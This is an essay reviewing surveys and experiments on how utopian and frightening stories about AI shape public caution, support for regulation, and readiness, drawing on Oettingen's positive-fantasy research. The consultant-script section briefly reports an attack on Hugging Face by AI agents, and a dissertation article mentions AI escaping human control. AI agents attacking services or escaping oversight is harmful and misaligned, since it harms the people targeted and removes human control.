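In the first round of interviews, several students said they had used only basic assistants such as Siri. By the second round, three years later, many had tried ChatGPT or image generators, and they relied less on films when they talked about AI. They were more concerned with misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Students in the first round often assumed that AI wouldn't produce real art for a long time, if ever, but that assumption had largely disappeared by the second.

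Using AI affected students' expectations in different ways. Some took the rapid progress as a sign that the films were partly right, while others felt that using the tools showed how much the films exaggerated. Using AI also gave students ideas for good futures, but these tended to be improved versions of the present, with much the same technology and society. The two rounds of interviews involved different students, and news coverage of AI had changed between them, so the interviews can't isolate the effect of using AI.

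### What the gap means for the critics' argument

If most people have no vivid AI paradise in mind, it can hardly be making them less cautious. The pleasant futures these students did imagine wouldn't justify much risk. Suppose AI made everyday life 5 per cent better without lengthening it. Under Bostrom's simplest formula, the highest acceptable risk would then be about 5 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for a life of 1,400 years.

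The critics could still be right about people who read utopian essays. The interviews show what students could imagine unaided, and someone with no picture of her own may be especially impressed by a good writer's. The researchers excluded technical students, so the critics could also be right about enthusiasts and developers. *Socio Technical Imaginaries of the Future among AI Pioneers*, a preprint about AI founders and developers, notes that researchers have studied how users and regulators imagine the future more than how these pioneers do. A utopian picture could matter a great deal even if it influenced only a few hundred developers. It could also matter if it influenced only officials, since the Royal Society report warns that false expectations can lead governments to let an industry grow without intervening.

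Frightening pictures might reduce caution too. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people feel little urgency about a disaster they place two centuries away, and that they may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film plot. But some participants in the Royal Society's workshops thought that fear of nuclear power had helped make its engineers take safety seriously.

The interviews with Budapest students don't measure caution, because nobody asked the students to accept or refuse a risk. The students were young, educated and from a single city. The researchers think the pattern may hold more widely, partly because Hungarian audiences watch mostly the same Hollywood films as audiences elsewhere. But the interviewers asked about robots and AI together, which may have prompted students to think of films about robots.

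### Hopes and fears that Britons recognised

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal report a survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the British population. Those who had heard of AI read eight one-sentence statements about what it might do, four hopes and four fears. They said which they had come across before, and used ten-point scales to rate how they felt about each and how likely they thought it was. The table counts only people who gave one of the three scores nearest the relevant end of the scale.

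| Statement | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hope: AI makes daily life easier | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Hope: AI strengthens the military | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Hope: AI medicine lets people live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Hope: AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Fear: AI replaces people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
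| Fear: computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |
| Fear: people prefer AI's company to other people's | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Fear: people become more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |

People recognised the hopes almost as often as the fears (about 30 per cent against 33 on average). This is consistent with the Budapest interviews, because someone can have heard that AI might cure diseases without being able to describe the resulting world. People also thought the hopes were more likely on average (32 per cent against 24), mainly because so many expected an easier life and smarter weapons.

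Of the eight scenarios, living forever is the closest to wish fulfilment. Only 19 per cent had heard of it, and it concerned almost as many people as it excited. The perfect friend worried nearly three times as many people as it excited, although the researchers had meant it as a hope. Many people evidently saw a drawback in the promise itself. However, people were reacting to plain sentences, and they might have reacted differently to a vivid description.

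Few Americans mentioned a paradise when asked what AI brought to mind. In a survey from March 2020, 1,936 adults wrote down the first thing they thought of. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports that 48 per cent gave general answers such as "robots" or "computers", 13 per cent mentioned dangers, 11 per cent science fiction and 9 per cent progress. Only 31 people, fewer than 2 per cent, wrote about a positive future. Many answers were only a word or short phrase, so some people may have pictured more than they wrote down.

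### Whether science fiction changes opinions

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in the same survey. Some participants read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, some read that it could spell the end of humanity, and others read both claims or neither. All participants then said how much they supported developing AI, public funding for AI research, and banning AI. The researchers combined the answers into a scale from 0 to 4, where higher scores meant more support for AI.

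Average support was 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence, 2.41 among those who read the frightening one and 2.50 among those who read neither. The difference between the hopeful and frightening groups was small (d = 0.17), and neither differed reliably from the group that read no claim. Pictures of menacing machines from films had no overall effect. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw those pictures with the frightening sentence, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw images of Siri and Amazon's Alexa with the hopeful sentence. One hopeful sentence therefore did little to raise support, though a long essay might do more.

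Outside experiments, it is hard to tell how films affect opinions because people choose what to watch. Someone may watch more science fiction because she already likes technology. Brewer and colleagues reduced this problem by re-interviewing 1,205 participants six months later and accounting for their earlier opinions. The most frequent viewers ended up about 0.06 points more supportive than the least frequent, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

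Viewing mattered more in combination with other habits. Among frequent viewers, predicted support was 1.77 for those who regularly talked about technology and 2.65 for those who never did. Among people who regularly followed technology news, frequent viewers were more supportive than non-viewers (2.89 versus 2.30). The researchers warn against overinterpreting these patterns, which together explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in opinions.

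Science fiction may also make viewers both more enthusiastic and more worried about AI, or people with those views may watch more of it. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,035 Americans about AI image generators. People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI art, but also more likely to believe it would take artists' jobs and steal their styles.

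### How ready the public is now

Recent polls suggest that the public is cautious about AI but poorly prepared for it. According to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, a King's College London survey found that two-thirds of the public wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. That question is more useful than asking only whether people want regulation, because it includes a drawback. A harder test would be to ask whether they would still want regulation if it delayed a cure for cancer.

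Hope for an AI-driven economy is also limited. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI* reports a poll in which 39 per cent of British adults saw AI as more of a risk to the economy and 20 per cent as more of an opportunity. The institute, which wants Britain to adopt AI faster, contrasts this with the government's emphasis on opportunities. If a hopeful vision is making Britain less careful, it seems more likely to be influencing officials than the general public.

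Enthusiasm doesn't always weaken support for safeguards. AI experts in the United States are much more enthusiastic about AI than the public, but *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) found that both groups worried about too little regulation. An earlier American report, *Media Messages and U.S. Public Opinion about Artificial Intelligence*, found that most people hoped AI would improve healthcare and more than half worried that it might eventually threaten humanity's existence, so some people must have felt both.

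These polls don't show which uses of AI people would restrict. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) criticises research on public attitudes for typically treating AI as a single thing. Someone could want AI to read their medical scans but object to an employer using it to decide whom to dismiss.

Preparation for AI lags behind support for regulating it. Only a fifth of the public in the King's College London survey thought the education system was preparing young people well for a world shaped by AI. In *More fear than hope*, Simperl (2026) reports that 60 per cent of respondents thought educational institutions could do at least a fair amount to prepare students for the job market, but only 36 per cent of students said their own university was doing this well. She also thinks the public pays far less attention to AI than specialists do, and that the messages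 that reach it are mostly about risks.

People may also doubt that they can influence how AI develops. In the British survey by Cave and colleagues, 62 per cent disagreed that they could. Some said they were too old for anyone to listen to them, and others said companies would go ahead whatever the public thought. People who feel this way may tell pollsters they want strict regulation but never ask a politician for it.

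## Experiments that test what stories about the future do to people's views

Polls can show that people want AI regulated, but finding out whether a story would change their minds requires an experiment that randomly assigns people different texts and compares their answers afterwards. Researchers have run several such experiments with texts about AI, mostly frightening ones. No published experiment appears to have shown people a vivid AI paradise and then measured how much danger they would accept or how strongly they supported safeguards. The existing experiments used other kinds of story or measured other outcomes, and some had nothing to do with AI.

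### Frightening and hopeful articles about catastrophe

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three of the groups read an article explaining that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping human control. One version covered only the danger, a hopeful version described promising efforts to reduce it, and a mixed version moved from fear to hope. The fourth group read none of them.

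The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale for the risk of an existential catastrophe, 9 per cent of people who read the frightening article chose the highest score, compared with 2 per cent of those who read nothing. Readers of the frightening article were also a third as likely as those who read nothing to choose the lowest score.

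Roniger also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles increased support. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three could easily have been due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that hope increases support for regulation more than fear does. Roniger attributes the hopeful article's result partly to its credibility and partly to readers' greater confidence that regulation would work. Readers who felt more afraid also tended to support regulation more.

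The results were different for a six-month pause on some AI development. The frightening article raised support for a pause the most, and people who felt hopeful after reading tended to support it less. This is the finding most favourable to the critics, but the hope was that people could prevent a disaster, and believing that is a reason to think a pause less necessary. The hopeful article didn't promise cures, long lives or abundance, so the study can't show whether the prospect of such benefits makes people careless.

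Roniger's study is more useful for testing the worry that good news about efforts to reduce the danger will make people feel the work is over and leave the problem to others. Compared with the control group, people who read either the hopeful or the frightening article said they were more likely to look for information about AI risks and talk about them over the next six months. The effects were small, and Roniger measured intentions rather than behavior. She also wrote the articles herself, with only one for each tone, so something other than the tone may have made the difference. She asks readers to treat the results with caution because she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

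### One victim or many

Another experiment comes closer to comparing vivid writing with plain writing. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports that 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about harm from AI and rated their concern before and after. Some stories followed one victim, while others used statistics to describe harm to a larger number of people.

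Concern rose after every story, but more after those about an individual. Participants also rated these stories as more vivid. Once the researchers accounted for vividness and how much control people felt they had, the type of victim made no detectable difference. The difference between the two kinds of story is better evidence than the overall rise, because everyone read a story and answered the same questions twice.

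A vivid story about harm can change how worried people are about AI. A vivid story about a cure might reduce that worry, or it might only make the cure more attractive.

### Writing a story about one's own future

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that helps people write about their own lives in an imagined future. A participant answers questions about her circumstances. The program then writes a plausible opening for her story, predicts how the imagined event would affect her and works out a plot. She continues the story herself, and whenever she pauses, the program suggests a few more words, which she can accept or ignore.

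The researchers tested the program on two policy questions, neither about AI. The first experiment randomly split 1,007 American adults into three groups. One group spent about six minutes writing about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut grants for training them. A second group read an existing story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new immunotherapy. The third used the program to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or a world in which sounds turned into colours. The second experiment, with 894 people, had the same structure, but the imagined event was a cyberattack on satellites and the existing story was a scenario from a NATO workshop.

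Afterwards, participants said how close the issue felt to their own lives and what they thought of the policy. The table shows how much higher the first group scored than each of the others, in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the issue felt | Reading the ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
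| How close the issue felt | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy | Reading the ready-made story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.54 would put the average co-writer ahead of about 71 per cent of the people who read the ready-made story, and an effect of 0.16 ahead of about 56 per cent.

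Writing made both issues feel much closer, but it changed policy views substantially only for satellites. The researchers suspect that people already had settled opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites. In the first experiment, people who knew little about science funding became more supportive, while those who knew more hardly changed. The second experiment also used different policy questions, but the researchers found little sign that this or other differences between the studies explained the difference in results.

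Many people already have opinions about AI in their workplace or their children's school, but far fewer are likely to have settled views on how long a company should test a superintelligence before releasing it. If the researchers' explanation is right, a personal story might influence people's views on testing more than their views on chatbots in schools.

The ready-made story in the first experiment, about a girl cured of cancer, is the sort of example a utopian essay might use. Subtracting one row of the table from another gives a rough comparison between people who read the story and people who wrote about something unrelated. Science funding felt about 0.44 standard deviations closer to those who read the story, but they were no more supportive of it (about 0.06 lower, a negligible difference). A moving story about a cure can apparently make an issue feel personal without changing what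 people want the government to do. However, the two groups did different tasks, and the story was about a treatment that already exists.

Participants' complaints suggest two ways a vivid AI story could fail. The 14-month wait helped some participants picture the problem, but others refused to believe it. One person thought the satellite story was "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Sceptics could similarly reject a claim as precise as the promise that people will live to 150. Other participants became so absorbed in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about the policy. Likewise, a reader who pictures her mother recovering from dementia might never think about safety tests.

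Ashkinaze and colleagues measured opinions immediately after the task, so the changes may not have lasted. Both of their imagined futures were bad, and they suggest testing good ones next.

### Whether one AI future distracts from another

Part of the critics' third claim is that a picture of paradise draws attention away from danger. Others say that warnings of human extinction similarly distract the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about extinction warnings in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

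Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions. Depending on the group, all five were about existential threats, present harms or AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers kept the style consistent by having ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

Headlines about existential threats from AI raised people's ratings of its capacity to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms didn't consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the expected impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline statistically significant difference. It disappeared in the third experiment, which had more participants. In every group of that experiment, people thought present harms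 were more likely than existential ones.

People can evidently take on a new worry about AI without giving up an old one. That makes a simple version of the distraction claim less plausible, but a hopeful picture might affect people differently, because extinction and biased decisions are both reasons to be wary of AI, whereas a cure for cancer is a reason to want it. The result also doesn't cover governments, which have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even if talk of distant threats doesn't distract individuals, it could still affect which problems institutions fund and regulate.

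### News about what AI can do

Reading about an AI breakthrough doesn't necessarily make people trust it. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) gave 1,491 American adults three one-paragraph news items, about language, medicine and romance. Half read about advances in AI, and the others read about scientific findings that didn't involve AI. After each item, participants said whether they trusted the advance.

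| Subject | AI news | Other science news | Trust in the AI advance, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | The models behind ChatGPT | How babies learn language through rhythm | 0.75 lower |
| Medicine | An algorithm that detects cervical cancer | An mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | 0.23 lower |
| Romance | Chatbot companions | The brain chemistry of love | 1.22 lower |

The gap was smallest in medicine, the most prominent field in utopian essays. Even there, people trusted the AI advance less, and their answers suggest this was largely because they found it less exciting. People may therefore resist promises about medicine less than promises of perfect companionship. This fits the British survey, in which the idea of AI as the perfect friend worried more people than it excited.

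But the paired items differed in more than whether they involved AI. Someone may distrust a romance with a chatbot without objecting to AI in general. Nikolova and Angrisani also didn't ask about trust before people read the items, so the experiment can't show that AI news made anyone more or less trusting than before. They didn't ask what safeguards people wanted either.

Favourable information can make people more willing to let AI make decisions, and the change can last for days. In 2023, researchers hired about 1,500 American online workers to judge the tone of eight expert comments. Some workers read comments mostly about AI's benefits, others read comments mostly about its risks, and the rest read comments about fashion. Four to seven days later, in what looked like an unrelated survey, the workers said whether they wanted algorithms to replace human officials in various public decisions.

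Workers who had read about benefits were 12 percentage points more likely than the fashion group to support using AI to decide where to increase enforcement, while those who had read about risks were 8 points less likely. Even people who had been sceptical of AI became more favourable after reading about its benefits. But the comments barely affected views on using AI for decisions about punishing individuals, such as whether to grant parole.

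This is evidence that good news can make people less cautious about AI, at least for some uses. However, the comments gave reasons, not detailed descriptions of a better world. Claims that AI is accurate and could make workplaces safer persuaded the workers most often, and these may be sensible reasons to change one's mind.

### Emails to state legislators

Utopian stories could matter even if they influenced only officials, and a field experiment shows that stories about AI at least catch officials' attention. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and others only described the think tank. The researchers counted how many offices clicked on the links or signed up for a webinar.

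Compared with emails that only described the organisation, stories increased engagement by 34 per cent and expert information by 28 per cent. These increases are relative, so if 100 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the plain description (an invented figure), about 134 would have responded to a story. The researchers conclude that stories work as well as expert information, but they don't claim that stories work better.

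One of the stories in Schiff and Schiff's experiment was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The first could be a reason to develop AI faster and the second a reason to restrict it. They found that legislators engaged equally with economic and ethical messages, whatever their party. But a legislator who clicks on a link may disagree with what she reads, and nobody measured whether these stories changed votes or opinions.

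### Scripts from campaign consultants

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI to small groups of conservative and liberal Americans, who turned dials to show their reactions as they listened. One optimistic script promised rapid improvements in health, lifespan, food production and the economy. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), participants didn't believe many of these claims. They also rejected the idea of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children, which Andreessen promised in 2023.

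If that reaction is typical, the critics have less to worry about, because people who don't believe in the paradise have little reason to take risks for it. But this is weak evidence. Engagious was looking for a persuasive argument in favour of safeguards, so it had little incentive to make the optimistic script, which represented the opposition, as convincing as possible. The firm's summary gives no scores or numbers of participants. The participants may also have been hard to impress, since only 8 per cent of American voters described AI as exciting in a poll in the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*.

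The firm also changed its script between rounds. In the first round, it cited warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei, which failed to convince conservatives that a catastrophe was plausible. In the second, it described the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and participants took the danger much more seriously. Many began to mention films such as *The Terminator*, although the script had referred to Hollywood. A real event seems to have made a familiar fictional future more believable. A disease that AI had actually cured might do the same for a utopian story.

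*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that warnings of extinction from AI are a poor way to build a popular movement. It openly aims to mobilise people in support of stronger policies, so it has a similar interest in which messages work.

### The nearest tests of a hopeful future

Researchers still tend to test how people respond to frightening futures without also testing utopian ones. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants read "Doomsday", a packet of articles about severe risks to society. The other four packets differ in the type of AI they cover and whether the language makes it sound human, and none presents an AI paradise.

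*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial registered for June 2026, is closer in one respect because it assigns people to one of three video conditions and measures their support for AI regulation. Most of its other outcomes concern jobs, income and redistribution of wealth, so its main subject seems to be AI's effect on the economy.

The experiment by Bingaman and colleagues may be the closest completed test of whether hope weakens support for safeguards. One hopeful sentence made no reliable difference to a combined measure of support for AI, but that measure can't show whether the sentence affected support for a ban in particular.

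Hoes and Gilardi used more text, with five headlines about AI's benefits, and in their second experiment they asked participants about support for AI governance. Their article focuses on the frightening headlines and doesn't estimate how the hopeful ones affected that support. But they published their data, so other researchers could check whether people who read about the benefits wanted less governance than people who read nothing.

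## Positive fantasies, preparation and proposals for hopeful AI stories

The fourth effect that critics describe, the feeling that the work is over, is mostly about what people do. Polls can miss it, because someone can say she supports AI safeguards and then do nothing about them. The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen has studied something similar for decades, and she finds that people who have pleasant daydreams about their own futures often make less effort. Defenders of hopeful AI stories, by contrast, expect people to work harder once they have a good future to aim for.

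### Expecting success and daydreaming about it

Oettingen separates expectations from fantasies. An expectation is a judgement of how likely something is, usually based on past experience, while a fantasy is a stream of images about the future, however likely that future is. *Self-Regulation of Goal Setting* (Oettingen, Pak and Schnetter, 2001) gives the example of someone who thinks she is unlikely to get a job but still enjoys imagining the offer. A positive fantasy is a daydream of this kind, in which success comes easily and nothing goes wrong.

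In one of Oettingen's earlier studies, students imagined how things might go with someone they had a crush on. Those with the most positive fantasies were the least likely to start a relationship with that person in the next five months. She found similar patterns among people who were looking for work, trying to lose weight or recovering from hip surgery. These are correlations, though, and people who were already reluctant to make an effort may have daydreamed more.

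The same essay about AI curing cancer could produce an expectation or a fantasy. A doctor who has read the research and believes AI will cure most cancers has an expectation, while a reader who simply enjoys imagining a world without cancer is fantasizing, even if she doubts it will ever come true.

### Daydreams and energy

Kappes and Oettingen (2011), in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, tested whether fantasies make people put in less effort. In their first experiment, 164 female students imagined themselves in beautiful high-heeled shoes. Half then imagined everyone's admiration, while the rest questioned whether the shoes were really so wonderful. The researchers measured systolic blood pressure, which tends to rise when the body prepares for effort. It fell by 1.7 points in the first group and rose by 0.2 in the second. The difference was small, accounting for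 about 2 per cent of the variation between students.

In another experiment, 49 students wrote about the coming week, either imagining that everything would go really well or writing whatever came to mind. Among the 40 who came back a week later, those who had imagined an ideal week had felt less energetic right after writing (2.27 against 3.00 on a five-point scale). They also reported coping less well with the week. But the questions about the week covered how disappointed they were and how it compared with what they had imagined, so imagining an ideal week could have lowered those scores just by setting a higher standard.

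The last experiment is the most relevant to wish-fulfilment scenarios. Eighty students ate salty crackers, and the researchers then let half of them drink as much water as they wanted. Each student imagined either getting a top exam mark or drinking a glass of iced water.

| Students | Change in blood pressure after imagining the exam mark | Change after imagining the water |
|---|---|---|
| Had drunk water | −7.1 | −1.6 |
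| Still thirsty | 0.0 | −4.5 |

The daydreams seemed to relax students most when they satisfied a pressing need, although the difference among the thirsty students could easily have been due to chance. If AI scenarios work the same way, a description of a cure for dementia might most relax the readers with the strongest reason to do something about the disease, such as someone whose mother has it.

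Oettingen and Gollwitzer write in *From Feeling Good to Doing Good* (2019) that positive fantasies help people feel accomplished and happy but lead to low effort and little success. Feeling accomplished before doing anything is much like feeling that the work is finished.

Kappes and Oettingen suspect that daydreams may help with easy tasks, such as returning a prepaid postcard or accepting a free trial of cable television, because they bring the action and its rewards to mind. A hopeful story about AI might therefore persuade people to sign an online petition for safety tests, but not to spend months learning how a hospital's diagnostic software goes wrong.

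### Reading about advantages and drawbacks

Positive fantasies may also affect what people want to know. In *Wishful Information Preference*, Kappes and Oettingen (2012) again asked people either to enjoy a positive fantasy or to question it, then offered them information about advantages and drawbacks.

In the first of three studies, 77 female students imagined wearing high heels and then browsed a website about their health effects. Those who had fantasized positively spent 3.9 seconds longer on the benefits than on the harms, while those who had questioned the shoes spent 3.8 seconds longer on the harms. This difference could have been due to chance. It was clearest among students who didn't expect to wear high heels much.

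In the second study, 207 people recruited online imagined investing in the stock market. They then ranked six articles by how much they wanted to read them. One was about how good life is for rich investors, and another was about research showing that wealth doesn't necessarily bring happiness. People who had imagined great success preferred the first of these, and people who had questioned their success preferred the second. The type of fantasy made a difference only among the roughly 50 people who had turned down a chance to play an investment game.

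In the third study, 188 people imagined a trip they were unlikely to take in the coming year, then chose one of five reviews to read. Among people who wanted to go, those who had imagined a perfect trip chose more favourable reviews (4.20 stars on average, against 3.57 for the others). Among people who didn't want to go, the fantasy had no reliable effect.

Most people who read a utopian essay have no plans to work on AI or its regulation, so they are like the participants who weren't serious about acting. If these results carry over, such readers might look for more good news about AI and skip reports on its failures. This would be a version of the third effect, reduced attention to danger. It would also leave them less ready, because readiness includes understanding what AI may bring.

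The stock market study also offers some support for the second effect. People who had imagined great success rated it as more desirable than people who had questioned their daydream of success (5.84 against 5.39 on a seven-point scale). However, none of the three studies had a neutral group, so the positive fantasies may not have made anyone less curious about drawbacks. Questioning a daydream may instead have made people more curious.

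### Picturing what stands in the way

Oettingen's proposed remedy is mental contrasting, in which people picture what they wish for and then the obstacle to it. In the 2001 experiments, female students in Berlin thought about solving a personal problem or about studying abroad. Each first listed, in a few words, four good things about succeeding and four obstacles. One group then wrote at length about both, starting with a good thing and alternating. A second group wrote only about the good things, and a third only about the obstacles. In one experiment, a fourth group wrote about both but started with an obstacle.

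The researchers wanted to know how closely people's commitment to a goal followed their chances of reaching it. The table gives the correlation between students' expectations of success and three signs of commitment. A correlation of 0 means that students who expected to fail were just as committed as those who expected to succeed.

| What students wrote about | Number of plans they made | Disappointment if they never went abroad | How soon they acted on a personal problem |
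|---|---|---|---|
| Wish, then obstacle | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Wish only | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Obstacle only | 0.00 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| Obstacle, then wish | Not tested | Not tested | −0.05 |

The figures for plans come from 136 students, those for disappointment from 87 and those for speed from 151. Mental contrasting made confident students more committed, but it tended to make those who doubted they would succeed less committed. Students who only daydreamed were moderately committed whatever their chances. They tried too little when their chances were good and too hard when their chances were poor.

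The students who wrote only about their wish had listed four obstacles a few minutes earlier, yet their commitment still didn't depend on their chances of success. If the same is true of AI, a sentence admitting that the technology has risks won't have much effect on someone who then spends an hour reading about an AI paradise.

It also mattered whether people thought about the pleasant future or the obstacle first. Oettingen and her colleagues think that when the obstacle comes first, the pleasant future feels like a relief from it, and people no longer see the obstacle as something they must overcome. Many warnings about AI end hopefully, as did the mixed article in Roniger's experiment, and that order may hurt readers' planning even if it improves their morale.

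The results held when the researchers accounted for changes in students' expectations. A daydream could therefore weaken preparation without making the outcome seem more likely, so the fourth effect doesn't depend on the first.

Mental contrasting may also work with fears. In *Turning Fantasies About Positive and Negative Futures into Self-Improvement Goals* (Oettingen, Janetzke and colleagues, 2005), people contrasted a feared future with the good things about the present that made that future harder to avoid, and their commitment again depended on their expectations. Oettingen is an author of all of these papers, so they aren't independent confirmation.

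### From personal goals to public readiness

None of these experiments was about technology policy. Students who daydreamed about exams or a trip abroad were imagining things they could largely bring about themselves, but a reader of a utopian essay can't cure cancer through individual effort. The closest research is about charity. In 2013, Kappes, Oettingen and Eesha Sharma reported that imagining a crisis happily resolved made people less willing to give when the request was large.

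Even if a picture of paradise does sap readers' energy, the effect on safety depends on how they would have used that energy. A citizen might lose interest in campaigning for safety tests, which is the case critics usually have in mind. But an engineer might lose some of his drive to build the system quickly, which could make the world safer.

Mental contrasting could also make some people less ready to act. Most people in the British survey by Cave and colleagues doubted they could influence how AI develops. If they pictured a good future and then the companies standing in the way, they might sensibly decide to spend their time on something else. To make them readier, a story would also have to give them reason to think their efforts could succeed.

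A nurse might imagine software that catches cancers early, then remember that nobody at her hospital has time to check it for mistakes. If she thinks her managers will listen, she has a reason to ask them for another staff member, but if she thinks they won't, contrasting the hope with the obstacle may only help her give up sooner.

### The case for hopeful AI stories

In *Positive visions for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rudolf and Florence argue that visions of what AI could do have shrunk as the technology has come closer. They think this is partly because pessimists concentrate on preventing extinction and policy workers don't want to sound weird. They believe people need "a target of what to aim for", and that humanity needs a compelling story of how things turn out well to work towards together.

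They also worry that warning about AI's dangers can help bring those dangers about. They note that Altman has said he became interested in AI through Yudkowsky, one of its best-known pessimists. And because AI systems learn partly from what people write about AI, frequent gloomy predictions might influence how those systems behave.

Another argument for hopeful AI stories is that fear puts people off. Amodei gave a version of it when he wrote that fear isn't enough to motivate people. Some advocates point to climate change, where the psychologist Per Espen Stoknes has warned that constant talk of disaster makes people turn away. They also cite health research in which people were more likely to take up exercise or stop smoking when messages described the benefits of doing so rather than the harms of not doing so.

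The health research supports AI utopias less than it seems to. A hopeful message about smoking describes what smokers gain by quitting. The equivalent for AI would describe what people gain from testing and supervising it, such as a scan result they can trust. A story about AI ending disease describes the benefits of the technology that needs the safeguards, which is more like telling smokers how pleasant cigarettes are. Frightening stories also don't always paralyse people. In Roniger's experiment, the frightening article raised support for a pause more than the hopeful one did.

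The sociologist Fred Polak made a much broader claim in the 1950s. In Vicsek and Pinter's summary, he argued that positive images of the future give a society energy, because people invest, build and organise around a vivid and compelling vision. This could be true even though it sounds like the reverse of what Kappes and Oettingen found, because a shared vision can lead to laws, budgets and jobs that keep people working after the pleasure of imagining it has worn off. Cause and effect are hard to separate in Polak's thesis, though, since a society that is already doing well has good reason to picture a bright future.

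Vicsek and Pinter want richer positive visions because the students they interviewed could describe disasters much more fully than good futures. A few of the students wanted such visions too, and one said that without positive utopias people "just keep going blindly" and adapt to whatever technology arrives.

### Which proposals include the obstacles

| Proposal | What people picture | Obstacles, costs and failure |
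|---|---|---|
| Rudolf and Florence's essay | Benefits ranging from less paperwork to the end of disease | A section on risks after the benefits, with few steps for dealing with them |
| The Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest | A plausible, positive world in 2045 | Major crises that people have already averted |
| Backcasting | A future that a group wants | The steps needed to get there |

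Rudolf and Florence describe the wish before the obstacles, as mental contrasting requires, and they take the obstacles seriously. They discuss human extinction, governments that use AI to dominate public debate, and people who replace their friends with chatbots. They also warn against letting AI systems improve themselves without great caution, and compare the task to running a nuclear power station, where operators must keep the reaction from either dying out or exploding. But they say little about who should do what, and after discussing the risks they return to describing the dream. They also write that medicine should cure every cause of death "as fast as possible", which is an argument for haste as much as for care.

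Other advocates mainly list benefits they want people to hear about, such as earlier diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, indoor farms and a personal tutor for every student. These lists describe only the rewards, so they are the closest of these proposals to the daydreams in Oettingen's experiments. They may still be useful to someone who has heard only warnings.

The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the 2023 open letter calling for an AI pause, has asked contestants to write short stories set in a good future. Vicsek and Pinter describe the setting as a plausible world in 2045 in which people have averted the major crises. A writer could show how they did it, including the sacrifices and failed attempts, or could begin on a sunny morning in 2045, after the hard work is over.

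Backcasting comes closest to mental contrasting. A group agrees on a future it wants and works backwards to find the steps that lead there. Suppose residents of a town want AI to read every medical scan by 2045, with a doctor responsible for each result. They might decide that the town needs trained doctors by 2040, an independent trial by 2035 and money for the trial by 2030. They would then have something to ask their council for next year. But a group can list steps without listing obstacles, and a cheerful group could plan every step without asking what would happen if the trial failed.

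Including obstacles doesn't guarantee caution either, because the effect depends on which obstacles people choose. In his manifesto, Andreessen pictured abundance and treated regulators as the obstacle. A reader who did the same and expected to succeed might become very committed to removing safety rules. For mental contrasting to support caution, people would have to see unsafe AI as the obstacle and careful testing as the way past it. None of Oettingen's experiments had people contrast an AI paradise with its dangers, so they provide no evidence that doing this would keep people careful.

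### Who chooses the future

Vicsek and Pinter hope that several detailed visions will circulate, rather than a single utopia that everyone agrees on, so that people can compare the trade-offs and argue about which future they want. They warn that visions supposedly good for all humanity may mainly reflect the interests of wealthy people in rich countries, and that technology companies could use hopeful stories to make their own plans look better. They therefore want marginalised groups to have a real say.

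Comparing several futures answers part of Popper's objection to blueprints for an ideal society, because it gives the public less reason to sacrifice everything for one. It may also make people more cautious, because someone who hears a rival group describe what it would lose in her favourite future has to think about drawbacks she might never have looked up herself.

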